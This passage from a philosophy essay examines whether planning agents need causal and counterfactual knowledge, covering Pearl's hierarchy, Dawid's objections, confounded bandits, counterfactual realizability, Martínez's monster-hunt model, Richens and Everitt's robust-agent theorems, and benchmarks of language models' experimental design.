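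That is a good objection to defining effects as patterns in trials. A Humean has to say that some effects depend on laws which summarise other events, as Lewis did for objects that never fall. But a planner's success may not require all of Woodward's definition. The operator's figure of 0.74 holds only for his way of choosing routes, so it fails when a program takes over. The figure of 0.65 for the lift stays about the same whether routes are chosen by coin, fixed rota or lottery, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the weather. The program is another actual way of choosing routes, so it does well if its figures hold for journeys chosen the way it chooses them.

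A planner's success requires a regularity that still holds when someone or something else makes the choice. This is more demanding than a correlation in a log, and one can test it by changing how the choice is made. Someone who believes in modal facts will say that 0.65 is useful because it *would* hold under any way of choosing that was independent of the weather, including ways that nobody ever uses. Perhaps it would, but no planner's success depends on those unused ways.

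### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a machine that optimises some property of its observed data is confined to the associational layer, whatever that property is. If he is right, a system that only watches might be unable to learn the regularities about the effects of actions that a planner may need. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a way around this limit in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

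In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what changed, then chose the action that would most raise a target variable. In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was on the main causal path to E, and the network had to discover this by intervening, since observing the new system was not enough. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than strategies based on correlations.

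In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen the expert test. Lampinen and colleagues also gave the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla a text game where it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The model's four worked examples covered only two of these features. It could still discover by experiment that the third earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

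These results don't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the training records included the results of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues write that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". The internet, for example, contains many scientific papers that report experiments. The results support the view that patterns in actual trials can be enough, even when the learner did not run the trials. But the evidence is limited to small systems with no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect agents with active training to do better in general. Earlier work had found that imitation did poorly on a related causal task.

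Later studies have examined what networks learn about causes when they are trained only to predict. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 small networks of the type used in language models, and reports that networks trained only to predict the next item reproduced the patterns of dependence that the true causal graph implies, even in contexts held out of training. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained networks to predict how several quantities change over time. They could recover which quantities influenced which by measuring how sensitive each prediction was to each past value.

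This is less surprising than it sounds, because dependence over time can reveal the causal graph if causes come before their effects and the data include everything relevant. The difficulty in the operator's log would return if nobody had recorded the weather. In *CausalNTP*, however, Arpit (2026) found that ordinary next-token training on text-like sequences did not teach networks to base predictions only on the causally relevant parts of what came before, whatever order the training data were in. Arpit argues that more data or larger models would not fix this, and proposes a different training method that generalised better to new conditions.

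### Choosing the experiments

An agent that can intervene still has to choose what to test and use the results well. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 306 adults and a machine that switches on when the right objects are on it. Some people chose their own tests. Others watched a partner choose tests and saw the results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the third group.

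The difference probably comes from being able to test the hypothesis one is considering at the time. It can't be that one group had causal information and the other had only correlations, because the watchers had the same record of interventions as their partners. So a learner can have the right regularities available and still fail to use them.

Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models, all of which chose their own tests. When two objects were needed, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in 1 of 24. The human figure was 34 of 51. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar 2025 finding, in which language-model agents reliably discovered the rule when any one object was enough but failed when the machine needed a combination.

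*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) directly compares watching with acting. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tried to identify which factors mattered in an environment, either by watching them change at random or by suggesting which to switch on or off. It did better when it suggested the changes (p ≈ 0.02). Because the factors changed at random even when the model only watched, this is evidence that choosing interventions saves time, but not that effects can't be discovered by watching.

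*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 language models on harder problems. The models had to recommend fixes for simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, in which output had fallen. Each system had about 25 controls, and an agent could run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix. The roles of the controls were random, so knowledge of real greenhouses was little help, and the data contained misleading correlations. In some systems, the correlation was the reverse of the control's true effect, as it is for the ramp and the lift. On these systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of its runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%.

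Across all the systems, GPT-6 Astra both fixed the fault and explained it correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Opus 5.5. The GPT-6 models usually tested a relevant control in the helpful direction, but they tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of their investigations. When an agent tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Liu, Peng and Shen (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, found a similar pattern in a different set of simulated systems. They attributed 94.5% of agents' mistakes to the design of experiments rather than the conclusions drawn from them.

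In the study by Chen and colleagues, a simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for a program that tried controls and doses at random. So a planner can use correlations to choose which actions to try, provided it then tests them. This method can still fail if the agent sees only a skewed selection of results. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents repeatedly deployed designs and tried to improve the survival rate. Biased early observations led them to deploy biased designs, which produced more biased data and strengthened the false correlation.

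Finding an action that works is also easier than finding out why it works. Only 55% of the working fixes in the study by Chen and colleagues came with a correct causal account, and *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports from simulated gene-like networks that "agents can fix systems they cannot explain". A successful trial may be all an agent needs to repair one fault, but it helps much less when the agent has to predict how changes will combine. In the study by Chen and colleagues, no model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults. Each repair in those systems recovers only part of the loss, and the agent has to work out that it needs both.

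## Counterfactuals about what already happened

An agent that has to explain a fault, and not just repair it, must ask about the past. When the robot takes the ramp on a dry morning and arrives late, its operators likewise want to know whether it would have been on time in the lift. The lift is on time with a probability of 0.9 on dry days, but that figure describes dry mornings in general. Whatever delayed the robot this time might have delayed it in the lift too. Planners choose future actions, so it isn't obvious that they ever need to answer questions like this.

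### Abduction, action and prediction

Judea Pearl and his colleagues Balke and Galles developed a procedure for answering counterfactual questions about past events. Pearl described it in *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, in an exchange about Tom Costello and John McCarthy's article *Useful Counterfactuals*. In his example, a captain orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, and both obey. Either shot alone would have killed him. Would the prisoner be alive if the first rifleman had not shot?

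1. Abduction: we use what happened to work out the background conditions. The prisoner is dead, so the captain must have given the order.
2. Action: we change the mechanism that made the first rifleman obey, so that he doesn't shoot.
3. Prediction: we calculate what follows. The order still stands, so the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies.

A planner already uses action and prediction whenever it evaluates an option. Counterfactual reasoning adds abduction, which can change the answer. Suppose the captain gives the order half the time. If all we know is that the first rifleman will hold his fire, the prisoner has a 50% chance of dying. Once we know that the prisoner died, we can be certain that he would have died even if the first rifleman had held his fire. Pearl also considers a rifleman who might fire out of nervousness. If the first rifleman has a 10% chance of firing without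 an order, the prisoner dies 55% of the time. The captain gave the order in 50 of every 55 deaths, so the probability that the prisoner would have died anyway is about 0.91.

We can treat the late robot the same way. In the structural equations for its journeys, the robot is on time by ramp on a dry day if a random background number between 0 and 1 is below 0.8. We can let it be on time by lift if the same number is below 0.9. The robot was late by ramp, so the number was at least 0.8. Half of the range from 0.8 to 1 is below 0.9, so the probability that the robot would have been on time by lift is 0.5.

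But other equations fit the same journeys. If delays on the ramp have nothing to do with delays in the lift, each route should have its own background number. In that case a slow ramp is no evidence about the lift, and the answer goes back to 0.9. We can't learn which equations are right from trials of the two routes, because the robot makes each delivery only once.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) show that this problem is general, because a network of probabilities always fits several sets of equations that give different answers to counterfactual questions. They also show that the probabilities often bound the answer. The lift is late on 10% of dry days and the ramp on 20%, so the lift would have been late on at most half of the dry days when the ramp was late. The probability that the lift would have been on time is therefore between 0.5 and 1.

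### Two models that agree on every trial

Sometimes the bounds exclude nothing. Suppose X is 1 if a patient takes a drug, Y is 1 if he recovers, and each is 0 otherwise. A background factor U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently for each patient. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| U | First model: Y without drug | First model: Y with drug | Second model: Y without drug | Second model: Y with drug |
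|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first model, the drug does nothing. In the second, it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. A randomised trial would give the same results in both cases, because half of those given the drug would recover, and so would half of those not given it. A larger trial would only estimate these rates more precisely.

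If a patient took the drug and recovered, then X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first model, U must have been 1, so he would have recovered without the drug, while in the second, U must have been 0, so he would not have. The two models give opposite answers, each with certainty. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this gap between interventions and counterfactuals.

A doctor deciding whether to give the drug to the next patient doesn't need to know which model is right, because in both models the chance of recovery is 50% with or without the drug.

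### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks cases like this are a reason to avoid counterfactuals. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argues that we can never observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment or check our assumptions about it, even though our conclusions may depend on them. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for working out the likely effects of an action. He also proposes a principle, "Jeffreys's Law", that models we can't tell apart by observation should lead to the same inferences. Using one of the two drug models to say what would have happened to the recovered patient violates this principle.

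Dawid distinguishes asking whether aspirin will help my headache from asking whether my headache went away because I took aspirin. We can answer the first question by comparing how often headaches go away with and without aspirin. That is enough for a decision, and it doesn't require us to say what would have happened to any one headache. Dawid (2014) still favours this decision-theoretic approach, which he says needs only a very small extension of standard statistical methods.

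Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. Ohm's law implies that if the current through a resistor had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too. Nobody can pass two different currents through the same resistor at the same moment, but physicists can still test the law. Pearl thinks counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions. On his reading, the second aspirin question is about how likely the drug is to help this person's next headache, given that it worked on the last one. We can test that by following people through many headaches, as long as they don't change in relevant ways from one headache to the next.

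Whether this works for the two drug models depends on U. Suppose U is a lasting trait, such as a gene, and the illness comes back. If we withhold the drug from patients who recovered with it last time, all of them will recover again under the first model and none will under the second. But if U is a fresh coin toss in each episode, half of these patients will recover in every later episode whichever model is right, even though the models still imply different outcomes for the first episode had they not taken the drug.

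So Pearl is right about lasting traits, and abduction is also useful to a planner when it reveals them. If a blocked corridor made the robot late and the corridor is still blocked tomorrow, it helps to have inferred from the delay that something is in the way. This inference is useful because the background condition persists, which is a regularity. With a fresh toss each time, the planner can't reuse what it learns by abduction.

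Pearl also argues against Dawid that a wrong counterfactual conclusion does no harm if it has no practical consequences, and that if it does have them, we can test it by whether the decisions based on it turn out to be correct. The second claim doesn't always hold. Suppose a court has to compensate patients harmed by the drug, and a patient took it and didn't recover. He should get nothing if the first model is right and full compensation if the second is. The decision has large practical consequences, but if U is a fresh toss, nothing that happens afterwards will reveal whether the court decided correctly.

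Pearl's better argument is about how science makes progress. He distinguishes pragmatic empiricists, who insist on testable questions but use any theory that helps to answer them, from dogmatic ones, who want every term in a theory to be testable. He compares Dawid's position to Babylonian astronomy, which predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks did, but a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the size of the earth. Pearl accepts that researchers could have derived many results about causes without counterfactuals, but points out that they didn't. This is a good reason to let researchers use counterfactual models, but not to believe everything the models imply about individual patients.

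James Robins and Sander Greenland also criticised Dawid in a comment published alongside Pearl's, arguing that he focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everyone follows instructions. They argue that researchers can't avoid counterfactuals or something logically equivalent when some patients don't take their assigned treatment, or when there was no experiment. The phrase "logically equivalent" leaves open whether researchers need claims about individual cases or only assumptions that serve the same purpose.

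The disagreement over testing continues. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts that even randomised experiments can't falsify many counterfactual statements. It separates the part of a causal model that experiments can usually test from a counterfactual part that the analyst has to choose.

### Learning from a near collision

*Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999) focuses more on what we can do with counterfactuals than on whether we can test them. It argues that they let a reasoner learn from experiences it didn't quite have. For example, suppose a driver overtakes near the top of a hill without crashing, and his passenger points out that they would have crashed if a car had been coming the other way. If the driver accepts this, he will be more careful in future.

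They call a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect behaviour. The one about the hill is useful because it implies that passing in those conditions is unsafe, which isn't itself a counterfactual. Their example of a counterfactual with no obvious use is that if Caesar had been in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults.

Pearl objected that all true counterfactuals are useful, since they convey the same kind of knowledge as scientific laws. He thought one could replace "counterfactual" with "knowledge" throughout Costello and McCarthy's list of uses and everything in it would still be true. He also wanted a general rule for evaluating counterfactuals. Everyone agrees that we should change one thing and keep the rest fixed, but Pearl thought we must keep mechanisms fixed, such as the second rifleman's obedience, and not just any facts.

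Costello and McCarthy answered that the firing-squad counterfactual follows from a theory alone, without drawing on any particular experience. Believing the counterfactual wouldn't help anyone design a better firing squad or help the prisoner escape. They conceded that their account doesn't explain where the mechanisms come from.

Both sides seem to be partly right. Pearl's rule explains how the driver can work out that there would have been a crash. He holds his speed, the width of the road and the time he needed to overtake fixed, and adds an oncoming car. Costello and McCarthy explain that doing this is useful because it teaches him something about the next hill. Once he has learned that passing there is unsafe, he no longer needs the counterfactual. A driver who had read about blind hills in a manual could be just as careful without having had a narrow escape. The counterfactual also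 leaves out how often cars come over the hill, which the driver needs to know.

People do seem to use counterfactuals in this way. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a study of pilots' reports after near misses. One pilot noted that he would not have started to land if he had understood the controller, and then resolved to repeat all spoken instructions back in future. That resolution makes the next flight safer, and he reached it by reasoning about the near miss rather than by having an accident.

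### Using one's own inclination as evidence

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, make a stronger case that choice needs counterfactuals. A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In their example, a casino has two machines, M1 and M2, which can detect whether a gambler is drunk. Drunkenness and blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play, although the gamblers don't know this. The casino sets the chances of winning accordingly:

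| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Not blinking | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally common. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by sending gamblers to them at random. They find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win only 15% of the time. Neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine to the other, and a standard algorithm for learning which machine is better does no better than choosing at random.

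A gambler can do much better by noticing which machine he is about to play and choosing the other one. If he is inclined to play M1, he is either sober with no blinking lights or drunk with blinking lights. His chance of winning on M1 is then the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15, while on M2 it is the average of 0.50 and 0.40, or 0.45. If he is inclined to play M2, these chances are reversed. His inclination is evidence about the hidden factors, even if he doesn't know what they are.

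Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl express this as a rule, the regret decision criterion. An agent with inclination x should choose the action a that maximises E(Yₐ | X = x), the expected payout if it did a, given that it was about to do x. To learn the payouts, the agent stops just before acting, records what it was about to do, and sometimes does something else. It can estimate the payout for following an inclination from gamblers who were left alone, so it mainly has to learn what happens when it goes against its inclination.

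They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the total shortfall compared with a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine. Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours options according to how likely they are to be the best, had an average regret of 150.47. A version that used the gambler's inclination as an ordinary clue had 11.03, and the full causal version, which also used the records of gamblers who followed their inclinations, had 0.94. In a second casino, where M1 looked better in observations of gamblers but M2 did better in random trials, the three figures were 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71.

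This is good evidence that average effects from experiments can be too coarse to guide choice, but much weaker evidence that the agent needs counterfactuals in the sense that worried Dawid. Treating the inclination as an ordinary clue removed about 93% of the regret in the first casino. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) restates the rule as choosing the action with the highest expected reward given the patient's inclination, without counterfactual notation. Among gamblers inclined to play M1, those who play M2 instead win 45% of the time. This is a regularity that anyone can check by sending some of those gamblers to M2.

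Bareinboim and colleagues reply that not every variable is a legitimate clue. An agent needs causal knowledge to recognize its inclination as a legitimate clue, just as the robot's operators needed it to decide whether to divide the log by weather. That is true, but it means the rule raises the same problem the operators already faced with correlations. It does not create a new need for facts about particular past cases.

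The method works only if someone is willing to act against the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* points out that overruling a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical. Where it is possible, the result affects how much an automated system should leave to people. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between autonomy and good results, since a system that ignores what a human was inclined to do may discard information it can't get any other way.

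### Counterfactuals that experiments can reach

Pearl's hierarchy puts E(Yₐ | X = x) in the counterfactual layer because it combines what the gambler was about to do with the result of doing something else. Yet an experimenter can measure it. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which other counterfactual quantities can be measured. They call a distribution realizable if an agent could draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions.

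An ordinary randomised trial replaces a person's own choice. Raghavan and Bareinboim define another procedure, counterfactual randomisation, which leaves the original value in place and changes only the value that some of its effects respond to. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that a program for issuing speeding tickets is biased against red cars. A car's colour might also affect how fast it goes, because other drivers react to it. The auditors therefore let a blue car drive past other drivers, then make it red in the footage the program receives. They can then measure how the program treats a car that looks red but was driven as a blue one.

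The limits come from the assumption that each unit, such as a patient in a trial or a single play on a slot machine, can go through a given causal mechanism only once. Giving a patient an antidote and starting again doesn't avoid this limit, because he may have built up a tolerance and so counts as a new unit. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that an agent with the greatest possible experimental powers can sample a counterfactual distribution if and only if doing so never requires the same variable to take its value under two different conditions in the same unit.

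By this test, an experimenter can measure which machine a gambler is inclined to play together with his result on the other machine. The experimenter can't measure the gambler's results on both machines in the same round, because the gambler would have to play it twice. The second aspirin question fails the test for the same reason, since it asks what would have happened without aspirin to a headache that went away with it.

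The counterfactual quantities that can be measured can be valuable. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college with one program that screens applicants for admission and another that screens them for scholarships. The college wants to know whether an applicant who was admitted but refused a scholarship would also have been refused if her application had indicated a different race. It can find out by sending each program the same CV under a different name. In their simulations, nearly half of 1,000 pairs of programs trained with fairness measures from ordinary experiments still had a disparity of more than 5%. Pairs trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within that limit. This assumes that only the name indicates race.

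Another simulation involves someone who wants to stay within a daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she can use a desktop or a phone:

| Strategy | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 0.65 |
| Choose a device at random | 0.70 |
| Use her inclination as evidence | 0.75 |
| Also log in on a random device first and use the adverts she sees as evidence | 0.80 |

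Here, a standard algorithm that treated her inclination and the adverts as ordinary clues did much worse than the best strategy, because it ignored how the two were related. So a causal model can be essential for deciding what to randomise and what to record. But the 0.80 is still a success rate over actual evenings, which she could check by keeping a diary. Raghavan and Bareinboim also prove that no strategy does better in bandit problems with this structure. Nobody can sample most of the other counterfactual distributions that a cleverer strategy might use.

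An agent may also be unable to do what the theory allows. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study bandit problems in which the available counterfactual actions depend on what the agent can physically do. They require these abilities to be stated in advance, because a mathematically well-defined counterfactual may not be available to any experimenter.

### What no experiment reaches

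The two drug models differ over a single patient's result with the drug together with his result without it, which is the kind of quantity that Raghavan and Bareinboim rule out. The difference doesn't matter to a doctor deciding whether to give the drug, but it would matter to a hospital deciding whether to pay for research into U. If the first model is right, a test for U would be useless. If the second is right, the test would let doctors give the drug only to patients it cures, and the recovery rate would rise from 50% to 100%.

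So a planner can have a practical reason to care which model is correct. This supports Pearl's view that counterfactual models lead researchers to new experiments. Trials could not distinguish the two models only because nobody could measure U. Once there is a test for U, doctors can run separate trials for patients with each value, and the results will show which model is right. The casino case is similar, except that the gambler's inclination is only a partial test for the hidden factors.

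Suppose, however, that nothing measurable before the choice corresponds to U, perhaps because recovery is partly due to irreducible chance. The two models then give the same probabilities for the results of every policy anyone could carry out, so a planner that cares only about how many patients recover gains nothing by knowing which model is right. There may be no right answer, since counterfactuals about chance processes may have no definite truth value. Cases like this therefore don't support an argument from successful planning to modal facts.

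Some planners care about what would have happened otherwise, as well as what does happen. A doctor might think it worse to harm a patient who would have recovered than to fail to cure one who would have stayed ill. She would refuse to prescribe the drug if the second model were right, because it would harm half the people who take it, but she would have no such objection if the first were right. Her goal therefore requires her to know which model is right, and no trial can settle that. She can assume one of them and act on it consistently, but no record of who recovered will show whether she has achieved her goal.

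## What an agent's success shows about what it tracks

Most agents, unlike this doctor, have goals whose success we can observe. We can count how many of the delivery robot's parcels arrive on time, for example. When an agent does well by such a standard, we might hope to infer from its success what it must be getting right, perhaps even that this includes modal facts.

Timothy Williamson argues in this way about people. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he starts from the ability to judge everyday counterfactuals, which is useful enough for evolution to have favoured it, and claims that this ability also lets us judge what is metaphysically possible. On his account, something is impossible if supposing it would lead to a contradiction. A person who can work out what would have happened if the robot had taken the lift can use the same method to work out what would follow if gold had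 atomic number 78. Williamson calls the capacity to think about metaphysical possibility an "accidental" by-product of the capacity to handle counterfactuals. He thinks sceptics can't remove this by-product without damaging our ordinary thinking about the natural world.

If he is right, the kind of reasoning that helps a robot deliver parcels can also give us knowledge of how things could have been at all. Manolo Martínez, in *Modalizing Mechanisms*, restates the argument more generally. Sensitivity to everyday modal facts is useful, which explains why we have it. We can't have it without also being sensitive to more remote modal facts, so its usefulness explains our sensitivity to those too. He tests this reasoning on an imaginary species whose livelihood depends on a probability.

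### The Monster Hunt

In Martínez's model, hunters live off monsters. Each monster starts unformed, then becomes an air monster with probability p or a sea monster with probability 1 − p. An attack succeeds only if it matches the monster's final form, and then earns 10 units. Attacking an unformed monster gains nothing, but a hunter that meets one can spend one unit on equipment to prepare. If the hunter puts a share x of that unit into air equipment and the rest into sea equipment, a successful air attack earns 20 − 10/e²ˣ and a successful sea attack earns 20 − 10/e²⁽¹⁻ˣ⁾.

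Each extra bit of equipment adds less than the bit before, so it usually pays to hedge. Birds face a similar problem when they don't know what next year's weather will be like. A few large eggs are the better choice for a bad year and many small ones for a good year, so it often pays to lay some clutches of each kind. For the hunters, we can calculate the results when p = 0.7:

| Share put into air equipment | Payoff from an air monster | Payoff from a sea monster | Average payoff, less the unit spent |
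|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.32 | 16.32 | 15.32 |
| 0.71 | 17.59 | 14.38 | 15.63 |
| 1.00 | 18.65 | 10.00 | 15.05 |

The best share x for any p maximizes the average payoff, p(20 − 10/e²ˣ) + (1 − p)(20 − 10/e²⁽¹⁻ˣ⁾) − 1. As x rises, the air term increases at a rate of 20p/e²ˣ and the sea term decreases at a rate of 20(1 − p)/e²⁽¹⁻ˣ⁾. These rates are equal at the best share, so p/(1 − p) = e⁴ˣ⁻². Taking logarithms gives x = 1/2 + (1/4)ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.71 when p = 0.7.

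When p is below about 0.12, the formula gives a negative share, and when p is above about 0.88, it gives a share greater than 1. Neither is possible, so in both ranges the hunter does best by putting everything into one kind of equipment. Between these limits, anyone who knew the best share could calculate p exactly.

Finding the formula takes some calculus, so the formula alone doesn't show that a simple creature could end up with the right share. Martínez therefore simulated hunters that could neither learn nor calculate. Each run began with 50 monsters and 50 hunters, and each hunter started with a random strategy and kept it for life. Hunters with higher payoffs had more offspring, some with slightly altered strategies. He did five runs for each of 201 values of p between 0 and 1. The correlation between p and the average share that the final population put into air equipment was 0.97.

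He concludes that simple mechanisms can become sensitive to probabilities, which he counts as modal facts. Some philosophers had thought that no bodily mechanism could do this even in principle, and he suspects they were partly worried that events that never happen can't cause anything. In the model, such events don't need to cause anything, because the population responds to how monsters turn out over many generations, even though no hunter ever sees one monster turn into both forms.

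However, only populations have this sensitivity. An individual hunter whose population evolved with p at 0.7 would still put a 0.71 share into air equipment if p fell to 0.3 overnight. It would then average 14.34 units, while the best share would still average 15.63.

The best strategy is also the same whether an outcome is unlikely or impossible. An ideal hunter puts nothing into air equipment when p is 0.1, just as it would if p were 0. When p is that low, its investment doesn't show whether unformed monsters can become air monsters at all. This counts against Martínez's suggestion that sensitivity to non-zero probabilities amounts to sensitivity to possibilities.

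### Chances or frequencies

Martínez describes a monster's development as indeterministic, so p is meant to be a chance. But the hunters' payoffs depend on how many monsters of each kind actually develop. Suppose p is 0.5 and, by luck, 70% of the monsters in one run become air monsters. Hunters with shares near 0.71 would then tend to have the most offspring, so selection would lead the population to match the frequency instead of the chance. A gap that large is very unlikely with many monsters over many generations, so the simulations are unlikely to include cases where the frequency and the chance differ much.

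The simulations may not have involved any real chances. Martínez wrote them in NetLogo, a modelling language that normally calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence. Unless he used another source of randomness, the starting value of each run determined which monsters would become air monsters. If it did, the hunters evolved suitable investments with no real chances to track, which favours the view that they track frequencies.

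Someone who believes in chances can reply that chances produce the frequencies in nature, so a population that matches the frequency carries information about the chance, as a thermometer carries information about temperature through the expansion of mercury. This is reasonable if such chances exist. But a Humean can say much the same, because on the best-system account the chance is whatever probability best summarises the outcomes, and the hunters would prosper whichever account is true.

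### Everyday and remote possibilities

The hunters' strategies reflect how likely monsters are to take each form, but not whether monsters could have been made of something else or obeyed different laws. Martínez concludes that an agent can be sensitive to everyday modal facts without being sensitive to remote ones. He accepts that people may be different, but thinks that showing this would require finding out how human modal thinking works. He also cites evidence that mice and monkeys estimate probabilities about as well as possible, which suggests that the ability is very old and doesn't depend on sophisticated reasoning.

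Williamson can partly answer this, because his claim was about creatures that reason with counterfactuals, and the hunters don't reason at all. A person who can suppose that the robot took the lift can suppose almost anything, whereas a hunter has only a fixed share. The robot's program is somewhere in between, since it might still calculate an arrival time if we set the speed in its simulator above the speed of light.

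But that arrival time could easily be nonsense. If the program is wrong about the lift, late parcels will eventually give its programmers a reason to correct it, but no delivery will ever expose a mistake about robots that travel faster than light. Evolution likewise removes only mistakes that reduce survival or reproduction. So Williamson's argument may explain why people have opinions about remote possibilities without explaining why those opinions are mostly true. He can say that we use the same reliable method for everyday and remote possibilities. But if Roca-Royes is right about essences, the method's everyday success is weak evidence that it is reliable in cases like gold with atomic number 78.

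### Doing well under changed conditions

The hunters do well only in the conditions they evolved in. Doing well when conditions change is more demanding. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to do this well enough must have learned at least an approximate causal model.

In the theorem's setting, an agent makes a decision that doesn't change its environment, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the environment's state. A shift changes one or more of the environment's variables in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for example by fixing a variable's value. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows what the shift is but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the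 best possible expected payoff. The theorem also requires that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could succeed without learning anything about it.

The delivery robot can illustrate the proof. It has to fit either rubber or plastic wheels before leaving its cupboard, where it can't see the weather or the lobby floor. Rubber wheels earn 1 unit on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one, and plastic wheels do the opposite. We want to use the robot's choices to find w, the probability that rain makes the floor wet.

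1. Under a shift that makes it rain, the robot chooses rubber wheels, so w is at least 0.5.
2. Under a shift that dries the floor whatever the weather, it chooses plastic wheels.
3. We mix these shifts, so that it rains with probability q and otherwise the floor is dry. The floor is then wet with probability qw, and rubber wheels are better when qw is above 0.5.
4. We raise q from 0 and record where the robot changes its choice. If it switches at q = 0.625, then w = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

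We can use a similar mixture to find the probability of a wet floor when a shift prevents rain. If that probability is 0.2, rain must affect whether the floor is wet. We can therefore infer the direction of a causal link from the robot's choices, even though the robot never observes the rain or the floor. By varying the shifts, Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. This works for "almost all" tasks, in the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions include tasks where a variable changes how widely payoffs vary but not their average, and so makes no difference to the best decision.

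If the agent isn't perfect but its regret never exceeds δ, we can still recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the largest possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch wheels anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, which would give estimates of w between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret. They tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and learned the causal models from the agents' decisions.

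This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which correlations almost never determine the effects of actions, because the robot's choices under the shifts already reflect what interventions do. An agent that had learned only how often rain and wet floors go together couldn't satisfy the premise of Richens and Everitt's theorem without further assumptions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases relate to their symptoms.

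The theorem assumes that the agent's decision can't change the environment, which is its main limitation for a question about planning. For example, it covers fitting wheels to suit a floor but not riding in a lift. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Reaching many different goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a later theorem that covers agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called the transition probability.

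A goal is a series of subgoals the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The theorem applies to an agent if, for every goal up to some depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6.

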